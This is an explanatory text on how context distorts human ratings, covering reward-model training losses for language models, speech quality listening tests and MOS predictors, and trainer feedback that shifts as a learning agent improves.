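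### What comparisons within a set learn

Within one set, the formula always gives the better answer the higher rating, whatever the weight, because H and F both rise with true value. If the rater chooses the answer they would rate higher, the two sets yield 20 comparisons, all with the right winner. These include 6 over 4 and 8 over 7, the two pairs ordered wrongly under squared error.

A and B also link the two sets. Raters never compared the answer worth 8 with the answer worth 4, but they preferred the first to A and A to the second, so a Bradley-Terry model that fits those choices has to score the answer worth 8 above the answer worth 4. If the sets shared no answers, adding 100 to every score in one set would not change the loss.

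These comparisons don't record how much better B is than A. This rater always chooses B, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as B's lead grows. It is 0.31 at a lead of 1 point, 0.05 at 3 points and 0.007 at 5 points, and it never reaches a minimum. B's final lead therefore depends on how long training runs and on any penalty for large scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove a similar result for losses that use graded choices such as "slightly better", and they add a penalty to keep the solution finite. Inconsistent choices would also keep the lead finite. If raters chose B 73% of the time, the best-fitting lead would be 1 point.

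Squared error has nevertheless done well in tests on real data. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 answers have both ratings and direct preferences, which allows a fair comparison of squared error with Bradley-Terry. On these data, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models trained on the ratings outperformed Bradley-Terry models by a large margin. Wang and colleagues found a smaller difference on the RewardBench benchmark, where squared error scored 93.0 and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5.

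In each RewardBench task, a reward model chooses between two answers to the same prompt. It can choose well even if its scores are not comparable between sets. HelpSteer2's raters also scored the two answers to a prompt together, so the reversal between A and B would not have arisen within a pair.

### Progress that nearly disappears

Suppose the weak set comes from an early version of a system and the strong set from a later one. The average true value rises from 4.4 to 8.0, but the average rating rises only from 3.94 to 4.00.

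The average rating barely moves because relative ranks average 0.5 in both sets, so only the average range value can change it, and that is 0.48 in the weak set and 0.50 in the strong set. The average range value depends on whether the answers bunch towards the top or the bottom of their own range, not on where that range lies. If the early system improved every answer by exactly 3 points, the new set would be {5, 6, 7, 9, 10} and all five ratings would stay the same.

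Average ratings can even fall when the answers improve. A later set with true values of {6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 10} averages 7.4, 3 points above the weak set. Its average rating is only 3.55, because one outstanding answer makes the other four look poor.

A developer who tracked average ratings would conclude that months of work had achieved almost nothing. Subtracting each rater's average, a common correction for severity, wouldn't help because the averages are already almost equal. The only evidence of a shift is that A and B, the two answers that appear in both sets, each lost about 4.5 points even though their text didn't change.

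A reward model trained with squared error has the same problem. An answer with a true value of 4 gets 3.70 in the weak set, and an answer with a true value of 8 gets 4.00 in the strong set, a difference of 0.30 rating points for twice the true value.

### The same gap in three sets

Rating answers against the others in their set preserves their order but not the size of the gap between their ratings. If the worst answer in each set is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, two answers worth 4 and 6 always have range values of 0.4 and 0.6, and only their ranks change between the weak set and the strong set.

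| Set | Rating of 4 | Rating of 6 | Gap | Part from range | Part from rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {0, 4, 6, 10} | 3.20 | 4.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| {0, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 10} | 2.70 | 5.30 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| {0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10} | 3.49 | 4.51 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

With w = 0.5 on this scale, the gap between two ratings is

gap = 3 × (steps in rank / (n − 1) + difference in value / range)

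The value term is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6 in every set. In the set of four, the two answers are one step apart out of a possible three, which adds 3 × 1/3 = 1. In the set of seven, three answers lie between them, so they are four steps apart out of a possible six, which adds 3 × 4/6 = 2. In the set of eight, the other answers all lie outside the pair, so the two are one step apart out of a possible seven, which adds 3 × 1/7 ≈ 0.43.

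The distortion in the table is entirely a frequency effect, because the endpoints are fixed. Changing the range can also change the gap between the two answers' ratings. The answers have the same ranks in {3, 4, 6, 7} as in {0, 4, 6, 10}, but the narrower range raises the gap from 1.6 to 2.5.

### Training on the size of the gap

Most developers use only the direction of a preference, but some training methods also use its size. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, describes subtracting a margin m from the difference between the two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the reward model needs a larger difference to reach the same loss. A 2025 edition of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains one simple way to set m, which is to subtract one rating from the other, so ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

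Suppose the reward model already scores the answer worth 6 two points above the answer worth 4. If the margin is the gap from the set of eight, the loss on this pair is 0.32. If the margin is the gap from the set of seven, the loss is 1.04, and the gradient that pushes their scores further apart is more than twice as large. This difference comes entirely from the other answers in each set.

Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the loss by m instead of subtracting m inside it. Under that rule, the pair from the set of seven would count 2.5 times as much as the same pair from the set of eight. On the HelpSteer2 preferences, models trained from scratch scored 91.5 on RewardBench with either the ordinary loss or the subtracted margin, and 92.7 with the multiplied loss. The strength of a preference therefore seems to contain some useful information, although we can't tell from this result how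 much context had distorted it.

Developers can also use gaps to decide which pairs to train on. A rule that required a gap of at least 2 points would keep the two answers when they are rated 4 and 6 in the set of seven, but drop them when they are rated in either of the other two sets in the table. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and lowered the average rating of the rejected answers from 3.70 to 0.92. These ratings came from a rubric, and the paper cautions that a large rubric gap is only a proxy for a large difference in reward.

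One possible remedy is to compare gaps only when they come from the same set. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to other signs of preference strength, such as how quickly a rater answers. It sorts comparisons into similar groups, for instance by rater, and uses only the order of the signals within each group. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61–83% of the data that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model needed for the same performance. The method assumes that a stronger signal within a group goes with a stronger preference.

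Rating gaps can violate that assumption even within one set. In the set of seven, the answers worth 4 and 6 are rated 2.6 points apart. The answers worth 6 and 10 are rated only 1.7 points apart, although their true difference is twice as large. Sorting by set would not remove this error, because the crowding that caused it occurs within the set.

A more direct approach is to ask raters which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. If a rater finds the difference between A and B larger than the difference between C and D, training requires A's lead over B to exceed C's lead over D. The method resembles the dot-pattern experiments in which Mellers and Birnbaum found that the order of judged differences stayed the same when the context changed. But Chittepu and colleagues built their main dataset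 from language models' scores, so their results do not test whether context affects human judgements of this kind.

Many datasets ask raters directly how much better one answer is, so no one has to subtract one rating from another. Raters still have to decide where "better" ends and "much better" begins. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters from one company mostly gave firm preferences on general, science and programming tasks, while raters from another company gave more hedged ones on multilingual tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. The first explanation would mean that the two companies' raters used the same label for different gaps in quality.

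Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the boundaries between such labels from the data rather than choosing margins by hand. But their model uses one set of boundaries for the whole dataset, so it cannot account for boundaries that change with context.

Distorted gaps do limited harm because developers rarely rely on them. Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models because it helped less as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

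### From the formula to real raters

The reversal, the lost progress and the changing gaps all follow arithmetically from the formula. Only experiments can show how closely the ratings people give AI answers match it, how much residual context raters bring, and how often their sets differ as much as these do.

*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) provides evidence that real people can produce the reversal. Hsee asked 83 students to imagine a goodbye gift from a friend. Some read about a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500, and others about a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the friend's generosity at an average of 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat.

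The formula predicts the order of the two ratings but not the size of the effect. The scarf is 89% of the way up its price range and the coat only 1%, so range values alone would give ratings of about 5.3 and 0.1. The students weren't told how many items sold at each price, so the ranks of the scarf and coat are unknown, but no plausible ranking would raise the coat's predicted rating to 5. The students presumably already had an idea of what a generous gift costs, a residual context that the constructed rater lacks.

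In another of Hsee's experiments, the ranking of two options reversed when people saw both. Students offered an average of $2.26 for 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup, and another group offered $1.66 for 8 ounces in a larger, underfilled one. A third group saw both and offered $1.56 for the smaller serving and $1.85 for the larger. Hsee's explanation is that people find an amount hard to judge on its own but can easily recognise an overfilled cup. When they see both servings, they can compare the amounts.

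A replication with 403 people supports the effect in separate judgements more firmly than its reversal in side-by-side judgements. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the SIPS psychology conference, reported an effect of 0.99 standard deviations for the scarf and coat, up from 0.70 in the original. The effect for separately judged ice cream fell from 0.74 to 0.32, and the evidence that people favour the larger option when they see both was also weaker. Side-by-side judgement may therefore correct the effect less reliably than the formula implies.

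The constructed rater is least realistic when a set contains only two answers, which is the usual case in current data collection. With no residual context, the better answer would always get 7 and the worse one 1, however small the difference between them. But in HelpSteer2, about 27% of pairs got equal helpfulness scores, which the formula allows only if the two answers have exactly the same value. Those raters must have compared the answers with something outside the pair, such as the written description of each score or answers they had seen earlier.

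## Speech listening tests and the models trained on their scores

Researchers who evaluate synthetic speech have run something close to the weak-set and strong-set comparison with real people. They have asked listeners to rate the same recordings once among only good ones and once among a mix of good and bad ones. They also train models to predict listeners' scores, so their work shows how context affects a trained model as well as the ratings.

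In the usual listening test, people hear recordings one at a time and rate each on a five-point scale. The average rating of a recording, or of all the recordings from one speech system, is its mean opinion score (MOS). Engineers call this procedure absolute category rating, but they have long known that a recording's score depends partly on the other recordings in the test. For example, clean telephone-quality speech gets a higher MOS when all the other recordings are telephone quality than when some have a fuller sound, as Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues (2021) note in *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models*.

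Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, however good or bad the recordings are overall. Speech researchers call this range-equalising bias. Despite the name, the tests described here do not separate the effect of range from the effect of rank, because removing the worst recordings moves the remaining ones closer to the bottom of the range and also lowers their relative rank.

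### The same recordings in five tests

In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) gathered recordings from more than a decade of public competitions. The recordings covered 187 systems, a count that includes natural human voices added for comparison. Some systems turn text into speech, and others make one speaker sound like another. In one large test, 304 listeners each rated one recording from every system.

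For the follow-up, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, sorted the systems by their original scores and ran separate new tests on roughly the best 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%. The tests used 200 native English speakers in all, and nobody rated more than one set of recordings. Each time the number of systems halved, the number of recordings per system doubled, so every listener still rated between 176 and 187 recordings.

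| Test | Systems | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall in a system's MOS | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 187 | 304 | 304 | | 2 | |
| Top 50% | 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Top 25% | 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| Top 12% | 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
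| Top 6% | 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

The score of a text-to-speech system from 2011 fell the most, by 1.28 points. The system had been among the best 11 of 187, and in the last test it was the worst of 11. The systems that ranked lowest in a new test generally lost the most, while a few of the best gained up to 0.15 points.

Harsher listeners don't easily explain this pattern, because they should have lowered the good systems' scores too. Chance is more likely to have contributed, because Cooper and Yamagishi chose the systems for their high original scores, some of which were probably a little too high by luck and would have fallen in any re-test. But each of those scores averaged 304 ratings, so chance could plausibly account for a tenth or two of a point, not a whole point.

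The original listeners may also have differed from the new ones in ways that affect ratings. But all four new tests recruited listeners by the same rule, and the 2011 system's score still varied between them. It was 0.89 points below the original score in the top-12% test and 1.28 below it in the top-6% test. The further drop of 0.39 cannot come from a difference between the old listeners and the new ones.

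Scores for individual recordings shifted even more between tests than scores for systems. In *AlignNet*, Pieper and Voran (2024) report that one recording's average ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 across the five tests. In one test, 41% of the recordings scored more than a point higher or lower than they did in another. These figures probably overstate the context effect, because each recording had only 4 to 12 ratings per test, and an average of four ratings can easily be half a point off by chance.

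### More differences between the best systems

The top 11 systems form 55 pairs, of which 2 differed significantly in the original test and 25 in the top-6% test. Range-frequency theory predicts that gaps between ratings widen when the range narrows, which would make differences easier to detect. Extra ratings would also make differences easier to detect, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the top-50% test found 11 significant pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original.

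The rise from 2 to 25 may still be somewhat exaggerated. The 384 ratings per system in the last test came from only 24 people, so they carry less independent information than 304 ratings from 304 people. Cooper and Yamagishi also made their significance threshold stricter to account for the number of comparisons, but didn't specify which ones they counted. If they counted every pair in each test, the threshold was stricter in the original test, which had 17,391 pairs, than in the last, which had 55.

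The order of the top 11 systems also changed. Their rank correlation with the original test, which would be 1 if the order were identical, fell from 0.83 in the widest new test to 0.31 in the narrowest. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that only systems whose scores did not differ significantly in the original test changed places, so the original order may have been unreliable.

That doesn't fully explain the steady decline. Any random error in the original ranking is the same in all four comparisons, and the narrowest tests had the most ratings. Perhaps listeners paid attention to different qualities once the obviously bad voices were gone. The range-frequency formula can't account for such a change, because it never reverses the order of two items in the same set. With only 11 systems, though, the trend is only suggestive.

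### How far the scale stretched

In the original test, none of the top 11 systems' recordings received a rating of 1. In the top-6% test many did, as expected if listeners were using the whole scale. But high ratings remained much more common than low ones, and the skew was strong in the narrowest tests. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, because they favoured the upper categories without having heard any of the worse systems. This is an effect of residual context, since everyone who takes a listening test already knows what a human voice sounds like.

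The skew alone is not conclusive, because five of the top 11 systems were natural speech, and a listener who judged only by position in the range would also have put most of those recordings near the top. The sizes of the falls are better evidence, because without residual context the range-frequency formula gives the worst item in a set the lowest rating, 1. A system that fell 1.28 points to an average of 1 would have started at 2.28, which is hardly possible for one of the best 11 out of 187. Even allowing for variation among the system's recordings, listeners seem to have moved only part of the way towards a purely relative scale.

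This partial adjustment also means that a test's average score can contain real information about quality. A developer who assumed these averages were purely relative and removed all differences between them would discard some of that information.

### Old voices beside new ones

*Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) reports the opposite experiment, which added better systems instead of removing worse ones. It took the best representatives of the older technologies from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a long-running text-to-speech competition, and retested them beside four modern systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013.

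Their order stayed the same, but Cooper and Yamagishi note that a significant difference between two of them disappeared. This is consistent with the result of the narrower tests, because a wider range leaves less of the scale for any given difference.

The nine-year gap makes the cause of the fall less certain. Listeners in 2022 had probably heard much better synthetic voices at home than listeners in 2013 had, so their residual context had changed as well as the test. Four later experiments by the same researchers tested the influence of the other systems more directly. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary by their research centre, ADAPT, reports that MOS was sensitive to the presence of both better and worse systems. The researchers recommended a method with fixed reference samples until something better is available.

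Published scores for Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system from Google, have fallen in a similar way. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a MOS of 4.53 from 2018, when its developers described its quality as close to human speech, then 4.20 from 2020 and 3.01 from 2022. They remark, half in jest, that the voice seems to have got worse over the years.

Those three tests were not designed to be compared. They used different listeners and sentences, and their rating scales did not always have the same steps. The versions of Tacotron 2 also differed in their training data, configuration and vocoder, the component that produces the final sound. Stronger competitors may well have lowered the later scores, but these numbers can't show by how much.

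### Predicting the new scores from the old ones

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers train models to predict MOS from the audio. These models are effectively reward models for speech, and developers often train them with squared error.

The VoiceMOS Challenge is a competition for these predictors. One of its 2024 tracks reproduced the problem a developer faces when a new system is better than any in the predictor's training data. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report that the organisers pointed teams to the original ratings of all 187 systems but asked them to predict the ratings from Cooper and Yamagishi's narrower tests. The final evaluation used 1,000 recordings from the top-25% test, half of which were also in the top-12% test. The same recordings were in the original data, so only the ratings differed. Because the ratings from the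 narrower tests were already public, the organisers did not reveal their source.

The baseline was a network that first learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio and was then trained to predict the original ratings. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025) reports that this kind of model reached a rank correlation of 0.921 with the human scores of systems in the 2022 challenge, where the training and evaluation ratings came from the same full-range test. On the new ratings, the baseline's correlation was 0.745 for the top 25% and 0.609 for the top 12%.

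Seven teams entered the track, and two did far better than the rest. Baba, Nakata and colleagues (2024) describe one of the two winning approaches in *The T05 System for the VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*. They also measured how well the original human scores matched the new ones, which shows how well a perfect imitation of the old ratings would have done. All the figures below are for whole systems.

| Source of scores | Rank correlation, top 25% | Mean squared error, top 25% | Rank correlation, top 12% | Mean squared error, top 12% |
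| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original human ratings | 0.679 | 0.413 | 0.702 | 0.223 |
| Baseline | 0.745 | 0.998 | 0.609 | 0.589 |
| Team T05 | 0.940 | 0.073 | 0.788 | 0.056 |
| Team T06 | 0.943 | 0.047 | 0.952 | 0.057 |

T05 solved much of the problem by collecting new human ratings. The team ran its own listening test on roughly the better half of the original systems and gathered 28,880 ratings. It trained its model on the original ratings and then fine-tuned it on the new ones, whose context was closer to the one the model had to predict. The model also combined features from a speech network and an image-recognition network, which analysed pictures of the sound's frequencies over time.

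The new ratings were not enough on their own. In later experiments with a slightly different version of the model, Baba and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.919 for the top 25% when they trained on all their datasets. The correlation fell to 0.718 when they left out their own listening test, and to 0.669 when they kept that test but left out a large public dataset of ratings of modern synthetic voices. Good predictions apparently required many examples of good synthetic speech as well as ratings from a suitable context.

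T06 used a different method. Its model predicted a score directly, retrieved the most similar recordings from a store of rated ones, and combined the two results. The team reported using only the supplied training data. If so, the original ratings contained enough information to recover the new order of the top 12% almost perfectly, even though the systems' original averages matched that order at only 0.702. Perhaps using similar recordings from several systems removed some random error. Teams could also check their predictions for the top-50% test on a leaderboard during development, which gave them some feedback from a narrower context. No other team came close to T06's result on the top 12%, so retrieval may not usually work this well.

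### Changed scores or a narrow range

The baseline's correlations were lower than in 2022 partly because people had changed their scores. But a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation even when nobody changes a score, because errors of the same size matter more when the true differences are small.

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a formula for the highest correlation that any model can expect to reach with a set of noisy average ratings:

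ceiling = √(variance of the true averages / variance of the observed averages)

The observed variance is the true variance plus the variance of the random error. If the true variance is 0.9 and the error variance is 0.1, the ceiling is √(0.9 / 1.0), or 0.95. If a researcher keeps only items whose true averages have a third of the original standard deviation, the true variance falls to 0.1. The error variance is still 0.1, so the ceiling falls to √(0.1 / 0.2), or 0.71.

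Cumlin illustrates this with 2,500 speech clips and an existing MOS predictor. The predictor's correlation with the human scores was 0.873 over all the clips, where the ceiling was 0.954, and 0.621 over the clean clips alone, where the ceiling was 0.816. The limits of the ratings therefore explain some of the predictor's lower correlation on clean speech, but the predictor was still well below the ceiling.

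In the VoiceMOS track, random error in the new ratings was not the main obstacle to predicting them. T06's linear correlation with the new system scores was 0.931 for the top 25% and 0.890 for the top 12%. These results would be very unlikely if random error prevented any model from achieving correlations much above the baseline's 0.750 and 0.608.

The predictor's errors also lower the correlation more when the systems' scores span a narrow range. In the 2022 challenge, the best baseline's mean squared error for systems was 0.148. If the systems' scores have a variance of 1, independent errors of that size give a correlation of about 0.93. If the scores of the best systems have a variance of only 0.16, the same errors reduce the correlation to about 0.72. These variances are invented, but they show that the correlation could fall to roughly the baseline's level without any change in the human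 scores.

The original human scores, on which the baseline was trained, matched the new order at 0.679 and 0.702. A model that reproduced those scores perfectly would therefore have ranked the systems about as badly as the baseline did, slightly worse on the top 25% and slightly better on the top 12%.

It is unclear how much the listeners' ranking changed, because random error in the original scores also lowers these two correlations. Repeating the test of all 187 systems with new listeners would have shown how well the ranking of the best ones reproduces when the context stays the same, but Cooper and Yamagishi did not do this.

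The change in score level is easier to isolate. In their later experiments, Baba and colleagues gave the model a label indicating which listening test's scores to predict. Its mean squared error on the top 25% was 0.465 with the label for the original test and 0.044 with the label for their own narrower test, while the rank correlation hardly changed (0.919 and 0.921). They conclude that range-equalising bias mainly harms predictions of absolute scores.

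The model's design limits that conclusion. The label is combined with the audio features in a single final layer, so it can shift every score by the same amount but cannot reorder the recordings. The experiment therefore can't test whether context changes the order, but it does show that most of the squared error came from a constant shift of roughly 0.65 points.

### Fitting a separate line for each test

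One listening test rarely supplies enough data to train a model, so developers combine several. If a recording averages 3.0 in one test and 3.8 in another, an ordinary model has to give it a single score, which cannot match both.

Mittag and colleagues proposed a bias-aware loss that allows each test its own scale. If ŷ is the model's prediction and y is the human score, the loss for a recording from test j is

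loss = (y − (b₀ + b₁ŷ))²

where b₀ and b₁ are the offset and slope for test j. With an offset of 0 in the first test and 0.8 in the second, and a slope of 1 in both, a prediction of 3.0 fits both scores exactly.

Training begins with b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1, which is ordinary squared error. Once the predictions correlate well enough with the human scores, the algorithm fits a straight line from predictions to scores for each test after every pass through the data, and uses those lines in the loss on the next pass. Errors that come only from a test's scale then have little influence on what the model learns about sound.

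The predictions can drift up or down together, because each test's line can offset the drift. Mittag and colleagues prevent this by fixing one test's line at b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1, so the model's output stays on that test's scale.

A simpler remedy would be to rescale each test's scores to the same average and spread before training, but this can make the problem worse. If one test contains mostly bad recordings and another mostly good ones, some of the difference between their averages reflects a real difference in quality. Removing it would make the best of the bad recordings look as good as the best of the good ones.

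The bias-aware loss has to separate real differences in quality from differences in scale, without labels to distinguish them. It can do so only if the model recognises similar sounds in different tests. If two tests had nothing acoustically in common, a change in b₀ could account for a real difference in quality as easily as a difference in scale. Similar recordings therefore link the tests, as answers A and B linked the weak and strong sets.

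Mittag and colleagues first tested the method on speech with added noise, after distorting the scores in four artificial and deliberately extreme ways. The distortions lowered the model's correlation with the true scores from 0.95 to 0.77, and the new loss raised it to 0.93. The gains were much smaller on six real speech datasets, each held out from training in turn. The new loss raised the correlation by 0.01 to 0.05 on five of them and lowered it by 0.01 on the other. They also chose the starting threshold separately for each dataset, which may have favoured their method.

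In *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, Akrami and Gamper (2022) estimated each rater's offset by comparing their ratings with other people's ratings of the same recordings. This can correct for individual severity, but not for a shift shared by everyone in a test. If a weak set makes every rater a point more generous, they still agree with each other, so every estimated offset is zero.

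### A small network for the scales

In AlignNet, Pieper and Voran replaced the straight lines with a small neural network called the Aligner. The main network gives each recording an intermediate score, and the Aligner uses a label for the listening test to convert that score to the test's scale. For one reference test, the Aligner must leave the score unchanged. The Aligner can learn curves as well as straight lines, which may help when a frequency effect has stretched one part of a scale more than another.

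Pieper and Voran begin by training the main network on the reference test alone. They then add the other tests and keep the main network fixed for one pass, so that the Aligner learns the differences in scale first. In their experiments, the Aligner had about 1,100 parameters, compared with 1.2 million in the main network.

They compared the methods on nine smaller datasets and on four larger ones. The figures are correlations with human scores across all the recordings in each group.

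| Training method | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All datasets together | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Bias-aware loss | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Training on one dataset first | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Training on one dataset first, plus the Aligner | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The order of training accounts for much of the improvement. The last two rows isolate the Aligner's contribution, which was 0.03 on the smaller datasets and not visible at this precision on the larger ones. The comparison with bias-aware loss is less direct because Pieper and Voran also gave every dataset equal weight in their own methods.

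In a stronger follow-up test, *Unseen but not Unknown*, Pieper and Voran (2026) trained three kinds of predictor on nine datasets together, with and without an Aligner. They took more care to keep similar recordings from appearing in both the training and test data. The Aligner significantly improved the correlation on seven of the nine datasets for a 94-million-parameter model built on a pretrained speech network, on five for a much smaller model, and on none for MOSNet, the model used in the original AlignNet experiments. The benefit evidently depends on the predictor and the data, but it is not confined to weak models.

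The Aligner also improved the largest model's predictions for datasets that were not in its training data. A new dataset has no label, but a developer can use the intermediate score, which is on the reference test's scale. A reward model in use is in roughly the same situation, because a new answer belongs to no rating session. A developer who recorded the session or batch behind each human rating could fit scales for language-model answers in the same way, as long as some answers in different batches were similar enough to link the batches.

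*WhiSQA* (2025) describes a predictor that uses a bias-aware loss and features from a speech-recognition model. Adding one dataset with an unusual score distribution still worsened the predictor's average performance, whichever other datasets were included.

The 2025 successor to the VoiceMOS Challenge reversed the direction of the 2024 task. According to Huang, the teams received ratings from separate tests, each with speech at only one sampling rate (which limits the detail in a recording), and had to predict the scores from a test that mixed all three rates. Every team beat the baseline, but many participants questioned the design because the data covered so few speech systems.

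*SA-SSL-MOS* (2026) reports that, on that task, models trained only on a different, more varied dataset ranked the recordings well but predicted their scores with large errors. The paper attributes the errors to range-equalising bias and to differences between the kinds of speech. Three passes of further training on the challenge data improved the results considerably. A small amount of data from the right setting can thus partly replace an explicit correction, although the further training also gave the models examples of the right kind of speech.

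### Using only the order within each test

Another approach is to discard the scales. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined speech datasets by turning their scores into preference pairs. Both recordings in a pair came from the same dataset, and the one with the higher MOS counted as preferred. An offset that applies to a whole listening test cannot change which recording in such a pair is preferred.

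Cao and colleagues then trained the same model in two ways. It chose the preferred recording in 80.04% of test pairs when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and in 75.83% when trained with squared error on the original scores. On a collection that neither version had trained on, the figures were 77.73% and 72.23%.

This is the opposite of the result on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, where squared error did better. A likely reason is that HelpSteer2 was a single collection in which raters scored both answers to a prompt together, whereas the speech scores came from five datasets with different listeners and ranges of quality. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is an inference.

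The speech benchmark favours training on pairs because both recordings in every test pair also come from the same dataset. As with RewardBench, a model can do well on it even if its scores are not comparable between sets. Bias-aware loss and AlignNet are designed to make scores comparable between listening tests, while a model trained only on pairs has to learn how the tests relate from recordings that sound alike.

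## Training a virtual dog: feedback that changes as the learner improves

Unlike a speech recording, a learner changes in response to the feedback it gets. When someone trains a robot with praise and criticism, the robot's earlier behaviour becomes part of the context for judging its later behaviour. Researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but fatigue could also explain the decline. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues looked for stronger evidence that feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving.

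### The same detour after three different histories

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The workers saw examples of all three behaviours before they began.

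After every step, participants moved a slider between punishments such as a mild electric shock and rewards such as praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. Each participant trained a dog for three walks, but the dog followed a fixed program regardless of the feedback. On the first two walks, the dog's behavior was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. On the last walk every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on its first step.

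| First two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad (improving) | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good (degrading) | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

A Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by the ranks of their answers, showed a difference among the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from both other groups (p < 0.01), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

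The evidence for a difference between groups is stronger than the evidence that the improving group gave praise, because the latter has a Z of only 1.71, or a p of about 0.09 in a two-sided test. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part or whether assignment to groups was random. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference, since everyone had already trained a dog for two walks.

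Range-frequency theory predicts part of the pattern. Suppose each participant's context consists of the three examples, the two earlier walks and the current one, and equally good walks each get the average of their ranks. The range is then the same for everyone, but the detour's frequency value is 0.7 in the improving group, 0.5 in the steady group and 0.3 in the degrading group. With w = 0.5, the improving group should score the detour 10 points above the steady group, and the degrading group should score it 10 points below the steady group. But the steady group gave the lowest average score, 28 points below the improving group.

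### How the same action earns praise and then criticism

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a learner chooses each action in each situation. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how likely the learner is to choose each one. The advantage is the difference:

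A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the learner would do on average, and a negative one if it is worse.

Suppose the dog chooses its route at the start and then follows it perfectly, so each route's value stays fixed. Let crossing the green squares be worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. An untrained dog that crosses the green squares 90% of the time and takes the detour 10% of the time has V = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. The detour's advantage is then 6 − 2.4 = 3.6.

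| Probability of green, detour, shortest | V | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 8.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 9.6 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

The detour is worth 6 throughout, but the feedback for it falls from 3.6 to −3.6 as the dog's other choices improve. Feedback for the shortest route also falls and reaches zero once the dog always takes that route. This would explain why trainers give less praise to a learner that has mastered a task.

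A learner that treated these numbers as fixed rewards could wrongly prefer the detour to the shortest route if it recorded 3.6 for the detour early in training and 0.4 for the shortest route late in training. The ranking of answers A and B reversed in the same way when raters saw one in a weak set and the other in a strong set.

The advantage function does not fit the experiment exactly either. A dog that always takes the detour has V equal to the detour's value, so the steady group's feedback should have been about 0, but it was −18.3.

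### When a reward weakens the behaviour it follows

TAMER, an earlier algorithm by Knox and Stone, treats feedback as a sample of a fixed quantity. It learns to predict the feedback for each action in each situation and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future rewards, because it assumes the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account.

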